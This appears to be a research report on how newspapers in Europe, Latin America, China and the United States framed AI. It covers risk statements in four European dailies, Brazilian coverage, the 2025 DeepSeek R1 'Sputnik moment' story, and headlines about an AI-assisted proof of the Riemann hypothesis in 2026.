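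La Voz de Galicia published more AI headlines before ChatGPT than The Guardian did (79 against 54), and many were about projects in Galicia and mentioned local people and institutions. Its low score fits the idea that reporters who already follow a subject write about it more calmly.

The fall in anxiety in the national papers seems to conflict with Ryazanov and colleagues' finding that coverage became more alarmed. But they studied free mass-market sites such as the Daily Mail, Fox News and The Times of India, and left out paywalled papers like The New York Times. They also measured danger directly, whereas danger is only one part of the anxiety index. Alarm may have grown more on popular websites than in the quality press, but nobody has tested this by applying one method to both.

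### Four newspapers, fourteen risks

In a later study, *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*, González-Arias and López-García (2024) looked only at risks. They read all 290 texts mentioning AI published in January 2024 by El País, the conservative French daily Le Figaro, the Belgian French-language daily Le Soir and Portugal's Público. They found 271 statements about risk and sorted them into fourteen categories. The most common was manipulation of public opinion (25 percent), followed by general disarray and uncertainty (13 percent), misappropriation of content to train AI (13 percent) and job disruption (12 percent).

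| Risk | El País | Le Figaro | Le Soir | Público |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion | 25% | 42% | 10% | 16% |
| Misappropriation of content | 11% | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| Disarray and uncertainty | 22% or 25% | 2% | 8% | 12% |
| Loss of privacy and security | 4% | 10% | 10% | 12% |

The article gives two different figures for El País's share of disarray and uncertainty. Either would be the highest of the four papers, which fits with El País being the only national paper with a rising anxiety index. Journalists at Le Soir spread their attention more widely, with the manipulation of desires and feelings and the dominance of economic interests as the leading risks, at 13 percent each. Only El País raised the concern that people who let machines write and summarise for them might lose the ability to do it themselves.

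González-Arias and López-García conclude that national contexts significantly influence how the press presents AI risks. The evidence for this is weak, because they studied only one newspaper per country. They offer several explanations for Le Figaro's 42 percent, including political polarisation in France, a stronger French technology industry and the paper's conservative line, but one newspaper isn't enough to tell which is right. Their earlier study found a 19-point gap on regulation between newspapers within Spain, so a left-wing French paper might well look more like Público than like Le Figaro.

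The sample is also small. It has 271 statements, an average of about 68 per newspaper, so one statement accounts for about 1.5 percentage points. The gap between 10 and 12 percent on privacy amounts to one or two statements, but the gap between 10 and 42 percent on manipulation is too large to explain by a few statements.

January's news probably shaped the ranking as much as national context did. The World Economic Forum had just listed disinformation among the gravest global risks, in a year when billions of people were due to vote. The International Monetary Fund published its warning about jobs, and The New York Times had accused OpenAI of using its articles without permission. These events correspond to three of the four leading risks. All fourteen risks were global rather than particular to any of the four countries. Público covered misappropriation largely by reporting on American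 lawsuits.

The newspapers differed in whom they quoted. Experts made 38 percent of the risk statements in Le Soir and 19 percent in Le Figaro, where politicians made 17 percent. Le Soir quoted no politicians on risk, and Público quoted nobody from a technology company. Across the four papers, the articles' writers raised 35 percent of the risks themselves, close to the share of opinions that writers in Spain had voiced a year earlier.

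### Brazil

The largest study of a Latin American country starts later, in July 2023, when ChatGPT was no longer new. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, collected 7,514 texts mentioning artificial intelligence from 13 popular online outlets over eight months and kept the 3,560 in which it was a central subject. ChatGPT was named most often, 2,922 times, ahead of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and Brazil came fifth.

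Hernandes and Corsi conclude that work and product launches dominate Brazilian coverage and leave limited space for social concerns. They base this on a topic model that put 1,089 articles in one topic about uses of AI at work. They report that a second, newer model helped to confirm some of the findings, but the categories come out in a different order.

| Category | First model | Second model |
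|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1,574 (44%) | 556 (22%) |
| Society | 927 (26%) | 944 (37%) |
| Products | 818 (23%) | 647 (25%) |
| Culture | 223 (6%) | 402 (16%) |
| Set aside | 18 | 1,011 |

The percentages exclude the articles that were set aside, which in the second model are those it could not confidently assign to a topic. Society is the largest category in that model, with topics including elections, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), regulation, health and copyright. The work topic shrinks to 266 articles, and many of the articles it lost may be among the thousand left unassigned. The claim that Brazilian journalists neglected social questions therefore depends on which model one trusts.

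Other evidence for the influence of companies is firmer. Fifteen of the twenty most-mentioned names relate to big technology companies. The busiest day was 13 July 2023, when Google launched its chatbot Bard in Brazil, and 19 of that day's 53 articles were about the launch. On 22 February 2024, the main story was a 277-billion-dollar jump in the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Elections were the strongest local theme. Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes from the 2024 campaign and required candidates to disclose their use of AI, and its announcement led to two of the four busiest days of coverage. Brazilians had lived through years of online disinformation about their voting system. That history is a better-documented national reason for a risk frame than the explanations offered for Le Figaro. Reporters also covered a case in which pupils at a Rio school made pornographic deepfakes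 of their classmates.

Much of the other material came from abroad. "The New York Times" was the most common four-word phrase in the articles, and most of the typical texts about AI's dilemmas and misuse originally came from the BBC World Service. Hernandes and Corsi think this reliance on foreign reporting cuts journalists off from local questions. The articles mention racism only 52 times, mostly in reports on the election rules. They also rarely discuss police use of facial recognition, although researchers had counted 209 such projects in the country.

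### Was it hype?

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, the Dutch daily De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their research, reports that the coverage showed fascination with ChatGPT but also tension and uncertainty about where AI was heading. Magalhães and Smit disagree, at least in part, with the many researchers who have accused journalists of hyping AI by repeating company announcements and exaggerating what the technology can do.

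They call the pattern "open-ended technological inevitability". Journalists wrote as though AI would certainly transform society but left open whether the result would be good or bad. They presented the outcome as a struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Writers in all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

The findings from Spain are similar. Statements about ChatGPT's limitations slightly outnumbered those about its capabilities, and the journalists were mostly distrustful. One of the most common favourable opinions was that AI's advance is inexorable, which is almost exactly the inevitability that Magalhães and Smit describe.

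Presenting a technology as inevitable can itself be a kind of hype, depending on the definition. Lewis et al. (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, argue that researchers should take hype more seriously, and they define it more broadly than exaggerated praise, as a flurry of attention and promotion. UMass Amherst lists their five types, which include attentional hype, the impression that something is especially important, and signalling hype, by which news organisations sometimes reinforce the idea that a technology is inevitable. By this definition, both an article comparing ChatGPT to the atom bomb and a fivefold increase in headlines can count as hype. The two camps largely agree about what the newspapers printed but disagree about whether to call it hype.

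Magalhães also criticizes the journalists, saying that by presenting AI as inevitable they ended up serving the interests of big technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. Essenfelder and Ranieri (2026) reach a similar view in *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial* ("News coverage of artificial intelligence"), which examined 104 news items in Folha and its rival O Globo and judged the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion. Folha could publish many concerns about AI while leaving out people who thought society could refuse it.

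Warnings may also benefit companies, because a frightening comparison with nuclear weapons also implies that the product is enormously powerful. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) suspect that some company representatives stress distant threats to humanity out of self-interest, because this draws attention away from present harms and makes regulation harder. Motives are difficult to establish from news texts, but in the January 2024 sample, people from technology companies made only 11 percent of the risk statements in Le Figaro and 9 percent in El País. If companies were spreading alarm through these newspapers, they mostly did so through other people.

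## DeepSeek's R1 model in American, Chinese and European news, 2025

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and ChatGPT all belonged to American companies, so journalists in China, South Korea and Europe had to work out what a foreign success meant for their own countries. In January 2025, American journalists had to do the same with R1, a Chinese model.

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company with roots in a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. AllSides (2025), a site that rates the political leaning of American news, carries a 25 January article that describes R1 as beating OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on several mathematics and reasoning tests. Anyone could download and adapt R1, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as o1, according to the Chinese service of the German broadcaster DW (2025).

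On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, shares in Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that companies use to train AI, fell by 17 percent. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* that the company lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. In Hong Kong, The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* reported that the Nasdaq index had dropped 3.1 percent and that DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store. Investors worried that if a small company could train a strong model cheaply, the big ones might buy fewer chips.

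The evidence that R1 was built "cheaply" was a training cost of about $5.6 million, the most quoted number in the story. Quartz noted that DeepSeek had given that number for a different model, released a month earlier in December. The Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported that the figure also excluded earlier research.

Specialists had noticed DeepSeek well before the crash. Pew Research Center's *Chinese company DeepSeek bursts onto the AI scene* links to a New York Times report from 23 January. Huanqiu, the Global Times' Chinese site, reported that social media posts abroad began five days before the news coverage and outnumbered it about ten to one. After the crash, DeepSeek became general news. Bulldog Reporter, a public relations trade site, counted about 70,000 media mentions worldwide by the end of January, but the article may be unreliable, because it also reports a stock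 market fall for OpenAI, which had no listed shares.

### "Sputnik moment" and "wake-up call"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on Sunday 26 January that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, many Americans feared that they had fallen behind. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, repeated the phrase for Fortune the next morning, half an hour before the New York markets opened. Hetzner's own text described a "technological arms race" in which China might be about to eclipse the United States. The race frame was therefore in print before the crash made it much more visible.

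That evening in Florida, Donald Trump told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, but that it could also be a very positive development because companies might get the same results for less money. The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek ‘wake-up call’ for US tech giants* led with the warning, as did DW in English, which called DeepSeek a dark horse in "the AI race". Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) put the positive remark in its headline, after House Speaker Mike Johnson's criticism of China. Meyer (2025) quoted the wake-up call in Fortune and described Trump's administration as blindsided.

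Both metaphors suggest working harder as the remedy. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) wrote that Sputnik had frightened Washington into a crash programme that put men on the moon and began decades of American dominance in science. Rampell works at Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI companies and would gain from a similar programme.

Sputnik is a rather poor comparison for R1. The Soviet state built the satellite and kept its design secret, while a private company built R1 and released it for free, so any American engineer could use it the same day. DeepSeek had also trained its models on American chips.

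### Where the race frame came from

American journalists had been writing about AI as a race for years. For *Contending Frames* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources published from 2012 to 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and used software to look for four frames in them. An article counted towards the "Competition" frame if "AI" appeared within 20 characters of a word such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry", "competition" or "Sputnik". Their list shows that the Sputnik comparison was a cliché of AI writing long before R1, and some writers had already applied it to AlphaGo's effect on China.

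Competition was the most common of the four frames, though its share of AI articles peaked in 2015, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The counts below cover the whole period.

| Source | Competition | Killer Robots | World Without Work | Economic Gold Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1,702 | 480 | 688 | 670 |
| PR Newswire | 380 | 27 | 56 | 208 |
| Forbes | 230 | 43 | 81 | 96 |
| CNN | 119 | 55 | 58 | 17 |
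| The New York Times | 105 | 121 | 79 | 7 |

PR Newswire and two similar services, which distribute companies' press releases, supplied 30 percent of all the Competition hits. The frame also covers rivalry between companies, and the search rule would catch a hospital using "AI to battle cancer" or a school entering an "AI competition". In The New York Times, killer robots were slightly more common than competition. Even in 2020, its biggest year, the Competition frame appeared in only 1.3 percent of AI articles, and most of the others reported what companies were doing. The true share must have been higher, because a strict word search misses many race stories.

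Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, analysed 2,106 reports on Chinese technology published in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal from 2016 to 2023. They found growing "techno-nationalism", meaning that the papers increasingly treated technology as a matter of national power and security.

In *Frame Analysis of Chinese Science and Technology Coverage in Mainstream American Newspapers*, Yang and Zhang (2026) read 356 articles about nine Chinese technologies, not including AI, published from 2008 to 2024 in those two newspapers and The Washington Post. They conclude that the coverage is rarely about science and mostly about politics, money and social harm. Their tables don't fully support this. The summary table lists 77 articles with a science frame, but the tables for the separate technologies add up to 137, or 38 percent of the articles.

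In the study's detailed tables, competition between countries appeared in 55 of the 135 articles about fields such as quantum technology, supercomputers and space, where China was claiming world firsts, but in only 3 of the 192 articles about clean energy and high-speed rail. American journalists seem to have used the race frame for fields where they thought China might win, and R1 suddenly made AI one of those fields.

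Yang and Zhang also describe two worries that recur in the American papers: that China gets ahead by copying or stealing, and that it no longer needs to. Both surfaced within days of the crash. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said on 28 January that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own model on their answers. Hetzner's article opened with the claim that R1 had destroyed the myth that China could only copy. In November 2025 the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) was still complaining in English that Western media had told a tale of "copycat growth".

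Neither study has a comparison group. American papers may also write about American technology largely in terms of money and politics. If so, some of what Chinese researchers see as bias against China is just how newspapers cover technology.

### Was it a race?

Some people in the industry rejected this frame at once. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said R1 showed open models surpassing proprietary ones, not China surpassing the United States, according to an AllSides roundup. He had an interest in this view because Meta gave away its own models. Some American outlets in the roundup also focused on other subjects: MarketWatch on cyberattacks against DeepSeek, Fox Business on share prices and Wired on the company's history.

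Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, made the best objection in a March 2025 interview with CJR. After the release, Zhou had watched DeepSeek's researchers discuss technical problems on X with engineers at American companies. Zhou thought the researchers were proud of their work and wanted their peers to see it. Chinese entrepreneurs mostly wanted to leave the "tech war" because it lost them American customers.

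Zhou also explained why their view seldom reaches American readers. Chinese executives avoid foreign reporters for fear that anything they say will become part of a story about the United States and China, and few foreign journalists can get visas to work in China. The race frame is probably self-reinforcing, because if DeepSeek's staff won't talk, reporters quote American investors and politicians, who favor it.

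The Sputnik frame fits the two governments. Washington was restricting chip exports to hold China back, and Beijing had promised to lead the world in AI by 2030. The frame fits the engineers much less well, and it leaves out the customers, who could now get a strong model free. A year later, in the technology newsletter post *DeepSought*, Siegler judged that the Sputnik moment had "sputtered", that the AI boom had carried on, and that the episode had been a hiccup with some lessons.

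Only one count compares American coverage with that of other countries. The Global Times' research institute collected 3,764 English-language reports on the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and Huanqiu published the results. China appeared in 62.9 percent of the American reports, compared with an average of 42.6 percent. DeepSeek appeared in 34.8 percent of the American reports, about twice the average, and the word "competition" appeared in 28.5 percent, nearly twice the average.

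The institute belongs to a nationalist newspaper that has long accused American media of being obsessed with China, and it published no details of how it chose the outlets. Still, the gaps are large, and the gap between American outlets and the rest must be even larger, because the average includes the American reports. Part of the explanation is probably that American reporters were covering their own vice president, JD Vance, who used his speech in Paris to claim American leadership in AI and attack authoritarian rivals.

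### The nation's fortune

Feng Ji, a producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, expressed Chinese pride in a widely quoted Weibo post, writing that DeepSeek might be an achievement that could change the nation's fortune. Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* reported the post on 28 January and noted that excitement in China had begun to build before the crash.

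Feng's word for fortune was *guoyun*. In *DeepSeek and Destiny*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Afra traces the word to the old belief that a dynasty's fate followed the stars. Afra writes that Feng "declared" DeepSeek an achievement of that order, without the "may" in Bloomberg's version. Chinese headline writers kept some of the doubt, and one asked, in Afra's translation, whether DeepSeek could really change the nation's destiny.

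On 28 January, Chinese New Year's Eve, a modest reply to Feng spread online under the name of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It said that the nation's real fortune lay in stubborn fools who used code as bricks and algorithms as steel to build bridges to the future. The reply was fake, and Liang had said nothing. On 19 February a commentary on People's Daily's website used nearly the same image, praising young engineers in Hangzhou for using code as bricks and algorithms as steel bars to build a bridge to the future. The commentator may have taken the image from the fake or from someone who had already copied it.

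The Chinese magazine Xinmin Weekly linked several subjects to the national theme in its issue of 24 February. One article paired DeepSeek with the animated film *Nezha 2*, which was then breaking box office records, and described both as rebels who were turning China into a country that sets the rules. The magazine said American chip restrictions had led to "reverse innovation", in which Chinese companies, short of chips, learned to use them efficiently. It also framed AI as a race, with phrases such as "global AI race" and "arms race" for computing power, but made the competitor that started behind the hero.

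The same issue was quite sceptical about the achievement. Xinmin Weekly reprinted a hostile question for Liang written by DeepSeek's own chatbot: was the low cost really a breakthrough, or did it come from cheap computing power that his hedge fund had hoarded? The writer remarked that this summed up most of the controversy, and that R1 proved only that Liang could make a model about as good as OpenAI's latest. According to a subheading, the real gap with America was in originality. But praise outlasted the doubts. In December, organisers of an annual language survey chose DeepSeek as China's domestic word of the year, and Xinmin Weekly (2026) quoted people in the industry who thought DeepSeek's effect on the nation's fortune was still underrated.

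### People's Daily at home and in Italian

*Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (Lupano, 2025) compares 27 commentaries mentioning DeepSeek on People's Daily's Chinese website with 15 articles from its Italian edition, all from about two months after the release. Lupano used software to find words that were unusually frequent in the Chinese texts, then read both sets closely.

The Chinese commentaries were restrained. They hardly discussed DeepSeek's technology and mentioned Liang only in passing. They grouped the company with five other Hangzhou start-ups as the "six little dragons" and treated its success as proof of what the Chinese people could do under the Party. Their most distinctive terms included "Chinese-style modernisation" and "non-state economy". Many came after Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs on 17 February, which Liang attended. Several praised China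 for sharing its technology with poorer countries and criticised America's "small yard, high walls", a nickname for its export controls. One insisted that China was not competing for "global scientific and technological dominance".

The Italian edition was less restrained. On 31 January it reported a drastic fall in American shares and said that DeepSeek had shaken the "invincibility" of American technology. Lupano concludes that official media are more measured when writing for Chinese readers than for foreign ones.

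However, the two sets differ in genre as well as readership. The Chinese texts are all commentaries, while the Italian ones include news reports because the Italian edition publishes so few opinion pieces. A report on a share crash is bound to sound more dramatic than an essay on modernisation. Chinese readers could also easily find more dramatic accounts elsewhere. On 28 January Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times, told his Weibo followers that DeepSeek "shook the myth of America's invincibility in high tech". The restraint seems typical of People's Daily commentaries, not of everything written for a Chinese audience.

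Lupano also contrasts the Party paper's silence about Liang with the attention he received from foreign journalists. But other Chinese outlets also took an interest in him. A Chongqing newspaper's *DeepSeek霸屏 谁是“大赢家”？* (2025) ("DeepSeek is on every screen: who is the 'big winner'?") had a headline saying he had once been the top scorer in the university entrance exam. Xinmin Weekly profiled him as a geek who still read papers and wrote code all day.

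China's English-language press answered the Sputnik metaphor directly. For *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, published in China Daily on 12 February, Zhou Shuchun (2025) asked DeepSeek's model about the metaphor and printed its reply. The reply advised people to stay calm and said that the inclusive nature of technology mattered more than "narratives of mere competition". The column presents this as a summary of online opinion, though a model built to satisfy Chinese regulators was unlikely to answer very differently. The reply also still described a race, in which China had risen from "follower" to "parallel runner".

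### A lead, data or control

Most of the American coverage described above was about losing a commercial or national lead. Data was another concern. The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek in any form, citing security and ethical concerns. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app at the end of January, and South Korea's halted new downloads in February. These decisions gave reporters in Rome and Seoul a local story that was not about competition over AI. Nobody seems to have counted how often European, Korean or Latin American newspapers preferred the privacy story, and DW's reports mostly passed on American news, so they can't show what those newspapers did.

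Censorship was a third subject. Western experts had expected it to hold Chinese models back, and ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* quotes a Stanford scholar who had doubted that these models could come close to ChatGPT. After R1, the criticism shifted from the models' weakness to their influence on users. A US House committee accused DeepSeek of spreading narratives approved by the Chinese Communist Party, according to *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

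DeepSeek's app poses a privacy risk because it sends what people type to servers in China. People who download the model and run it on their own computers avoid that risk, but then no government can supervise what they do with it. On 27 January, DW (2025) translated for Chinese readers a comment that the American researcher Dean Ball had made to reporters. He said small versions of R1 would spread quickly and run on local machines, out of sight of any central authority, including those enforcing American export controls. DW's article also credited these models with helping to democratise AI. People's Daily's commentators called the same property "technological equality" and presented it purely as a benefit.

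Chinese official media have generally said little about risk. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis of state-aligned outlets in which risks were almost entirely absent. When coverage of DeepSeek did mention a danger, it tended to be a foreign one. WNM, a small outlet that follows Chinese social media, describes a state television report that hackers using American internet addresses had attacked the company's website on 28 January. Xinmin Weekly's doubts about originality were closer to the American worry, and the magazine asked whether China was really ahead.

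## AI results in mathematics in the world's news, 2025 to 2026

Journalists covering R1 could write about a share crash and two rival governments. The AI milestones of 2026 were mathematical results, which hardly any reporter or reader could check, so newsrooms relied on mathematicians to explain what had happened and how much it mattered.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100 percent on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Huawei makes phones and AI chips, and Xiaohongshu runs a social media app.

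On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contained 372 groups of results, some on long-standing problems, according to China Youth Daily's *AI证明了黎曼猜想，丘成桐等数学家如何回应* (2026) ("AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis: how Shing-Tung Yau and other mathematicians respond").

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid, as Williams (2026) recounts in the newsletter article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

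### Thirty-one articles

This comparison uses 31 news articles about the Riemann proof from the two weeks after the announcement: nine in Chinese, six in French, five in German, four in English, three each in Spanish and Korean, and one in Japanese. They came from news searches using each language's name for the hypothesis. The counts below are based on their headlines.

This sample isn't random, and it has no article from El País, Le Monde or a large Japanese daily, though these papers may well have covered the proof. The only Japanese text is a post on a gadget blog, Danshi Hack's *Anthropicの数学者、Claudeと数学の未解決問題「リーマン予想」を証明したと発表。専門家の検証へ* (2026) ("Anthropic mathematician announces proof, with Claude, of the unsolved Riemann hypothesis; experts to check it"). The sample also can't show how the press handled the Olympiad scores or the 722 manuscripts.

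News about one famous mathematical problem can overshadow other results. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced an improved solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. None of the 31 headlines mentions it, though Williams thinks it would have been huge news on any other day.

### Who solved it?

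| Language | Headlines | Credit to AI alone | AI helps a person or works with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| French | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| German | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| English | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Spanish | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Korean | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Japanese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 31 | 18 | 13 |

The sample is far too small to show that German editors are the keenest to credit the machine, though they seem to be, and several of these headlines belong to the same story. The wording also varies within languages. In English, the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited an employee helped by AI, and the Long Island paper Newsday illustrated it with a photograph from Anthropic's stock market listing the day before. In Singapore, The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) credited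 the chatbot. Its web page was titled "Claude chatbot claims Riemann Hypothesis proof", as though the program had made the announcement itself.

In Spain, Libertad Digital's *Terremoto en la ciencia* (2026) ("Earthquake in science") credited artificial intelligence with solving the hypothesis after 167 years of mystery. On the same day, Murillo's *Un matemático resuelve con Claude, la IA de Anthropic* (2026), on the technology site Computer Hoy, credited a mathematician using Claude. Murillo's summary also reported that two mathematical communities had "approved the use" of Anthropic's AI, although they had only checked the proof.

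Writers in several languages used the image of a race and drew opposite conclusions from it. The image came from Alpöge, who wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the finish line. Murillo put this in the headline. Liu's (2026) report for the business outlet Yicai, *90后数学家宣称与Claude证明黎曼猜想，百年数学难题迎来AI解法？* ("Mathematician born in the 1990s announces proof of Riemann hypothesis with Claude: has AI solved the century-old problem?"), opened with Alpöge's line that Claude had been flying, dancing and shining at the end.

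The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, also used the race metaphor in an interview with Science and Technology Daily, *“数学进入了一个新纪元”* (2026) ("Mathematics has entered a new era"). He said AI had run only the last short stretch, after a long and difficult exploration by people. Coding these articles for a "race" metaphor would group Murillo's version with Maynard's, though Murillo's credits the machine and Maynard's credits generations of mathematicians.

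### Confidence by date

Headline writers showed doubt in several ways. French has a verb form for unconfirmed news, as in 24matins' *Claude aurait aidé un mathématicien à résoudre l'hypothèse de Riemann* (2026), "Claude reportedly helped a mathematician solve the Riemann hypothesis". German has *soll* for the same purpose, and Chinese editors used question marks or put "proved" in quotation marks.

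The date explains more of the doubt in the headlines than the language does. Of the 11 headlines dated 20 or 21 November, only one, from Agence France-Presse (AFP), stated the solution as a fact, compared with nine of the 15 dated later. In between, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had published their confirmation. They had also checked whether the theorem in the code really was the Riemann hypothesis, a question the British mathematician Yates (2026) had raised on the first day in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

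Some outlets were slow to report that the proof had been checked. 24matins was still reporting on 24 November that the scientific community had to verify it. In South Korea, Herald Business focused on the doubt in Jang's *167년 난제 ‘리만 가설’ 풀었다는 AI…검증 통과했는데 ‘증명 아니다’ 반박, 왜?* (2026), with a headline about why critics still say "not a proof" after the check. Its summary cited a paper's argument that the geometry in the code was empty, along with replies to that paper. The article gave the rebuttal about as much weight as the check, which had already confirmed both the code and the wording of the theorem.

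The next table shows the best-established outlet in the sample for each language. The French entry is *Un mathématicien annonce la résolution de l'hypothèse de Riemann*, from the public broadcaster Franceinfo, and the German entry is *Einen Tag nach Börsengang* (2026), from the regional daily Rhein-Zeitung. The images and risks come from headlines and summaries, except those for Science and Technology Daily and Danshi Hack, which come from the article text.

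| Outlet | Headline, translated where necessary | Image | Credit | Risk or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Daily, China | "Mathematics has entered a new era": Yau and two other mathematicians respond to the AI-assisted proof | New era, microscope | People using AI | Unequal access to computing power |
| Associated Press, United States | Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems ... | Holy Grail | An employee, with AI | None |
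| Franceinfo, France | A mathematician announces the solution of the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of an Anthropic AI | None | A mathematician, with AI | None |
| Rhein-Zeitung, Germany | One day after stock market debut: AI said to have solved the most famous problem in mathematics | Holy Grail | AI | The proof's own author does not fully understand it |
| Danshi Hack, Japan | Anthropic mathematician announces proof, with Claude; experts to check it | None | A mathematician, with Claude | An unclear explanation |
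| Herald Business, South Korea | AI "solved" 167-year-old puzzle and passed the check, so why "not a proof"? | None | AI | A gap in the proof |
| Libertad Digital, Spain | Earthquake in science: AI manages to solve the Riemann hypothesis | Earthquake | AI | "Vertigo" |

None of the 31 headlines mentions lost jobs or machines out of control. The closest thing to a threat frame is outside the sample, in Williams's subheading, which raises the question of whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

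### One story, several countries

Three German regional papers, Stuttgarter Zeitung, Märkische Oderzeitung and Schwarzwälder Bote, printed the same article, *Riemannsche Vermutung*. The headline, summary and article number in the web address are identical. All three filed it under the keyword "OpenAI", although the proof came from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Because the papers bought or shared one text, counting headlines would overstate how many newspapers had independently reported that Claude had found the "Holy Grail" of mathematics.

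Outlets that publish the same article can also frame it differently. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr published *突发｜黎曼猜想或被 AI 和数学家联手证明，Claude 立大功* (2026), whose headline reports that AI and a mathematician may have jointly proved the Riemann hypothesis and praises Claude for "great service", as one might praise a soldier. The site Huxiu ran the same text as *曝黎曼猜想被证明，Claude 立大功* (2026), which keeps the praise for Claude but omits the mathematician. The first table therefore counts the article once on each side.

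The broadcaster Euronews published one reporter's story in three languages within two minutes on 23 November. The English version was titled *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026). The German version, *Anthropic-AI Claude knackt Riemannsche Vermutung* (2026), also says that Claude cracked the problem and adds "jubilation and worry". In the French version, *L’IA Claude d’Anthropic aide à résoudre l’hypothèse de Riemann* (2026), Claude only helps to solve it. A researcher who coded these versions as examples of the British, German and French press would find a national difference that arose entirely inside one company.

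Without the repeats, the 31 articles come down to 26 stories. Seven of those are agency copy or retell another outlet's report:

- The Associated Press story, and AFP's *Le plus grand problème de maths du monde résolu* (2026), which the Swiss site Blick carried.
- The Straits Times article, which the paper marks as not its own.
- Kim (2026), in *"AI 클로드로 167년 수학난제 풀었다"⋯리만 가설 증명 주장* ("'Solved 167-year-old maths problem with AI Claude': claim to have proved Riemann hypothesis"), which the Korean site iNews24 based on AFP and the Financial Times.
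- Busan Ilbo's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026) ("AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, so who gets the 1.3 billion won prize?"), based on the BBC.
- Danshi Hack's post, based on Nature.
- DoNews' *Anthropic 数学家宣称已与 Claude 合作完成证明黎曼猜想* (2026) ("Anthropic mathematician announces proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude"), a Chinese retelling of Scientific American.

Only five stories clearly contain original reporting, and all five are Chinese. The other 14 are of mixed or unclear origin, so some of them may be agency copy too. Two of the three Korean articles relied on British and French newsrooms to report an American result.

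Brian Conrey, an authority on the hypothesis, told AFP that the news was a monumental moment in human history, but added that he had read only Alpöge's statement and not the proof. iNews24 in Korean and Yicai in Chinese both carried the remark and the caveat. *Un moment monumental pour l'humanité* (Pujol, 2026), on the French site Journal du Geek, almost certainly takes its title from the same remark. Much of what looked like worldwide awe to readers in these three countries therefore came from one mathematician quoted by a news agency.

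The five original Chinese stories are also less independent than they look. On 21 November Yau, Maynard and the Tsinghua number theorist Xu Wenqiang spoke to reporters at a conference in Shenzhen for Riemann's 200th birthday. Science and Technology Daily, China Youth Daily and China Science Daily's *数学家借助AI证明黎曼猜想？* (2026) ("Mathematician proves Riemann hypothesis with AI?") all based their reports on what the three men said, and all included Yau's line about a new era.

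### Does credit follow the flag?

None of the 31 headlines credits a country. Chinese newspapers named Anthropic and Claude freely, whereas in 2017 some Chinese journalists had orders not to mention Google in reports on Ke Jie's match.

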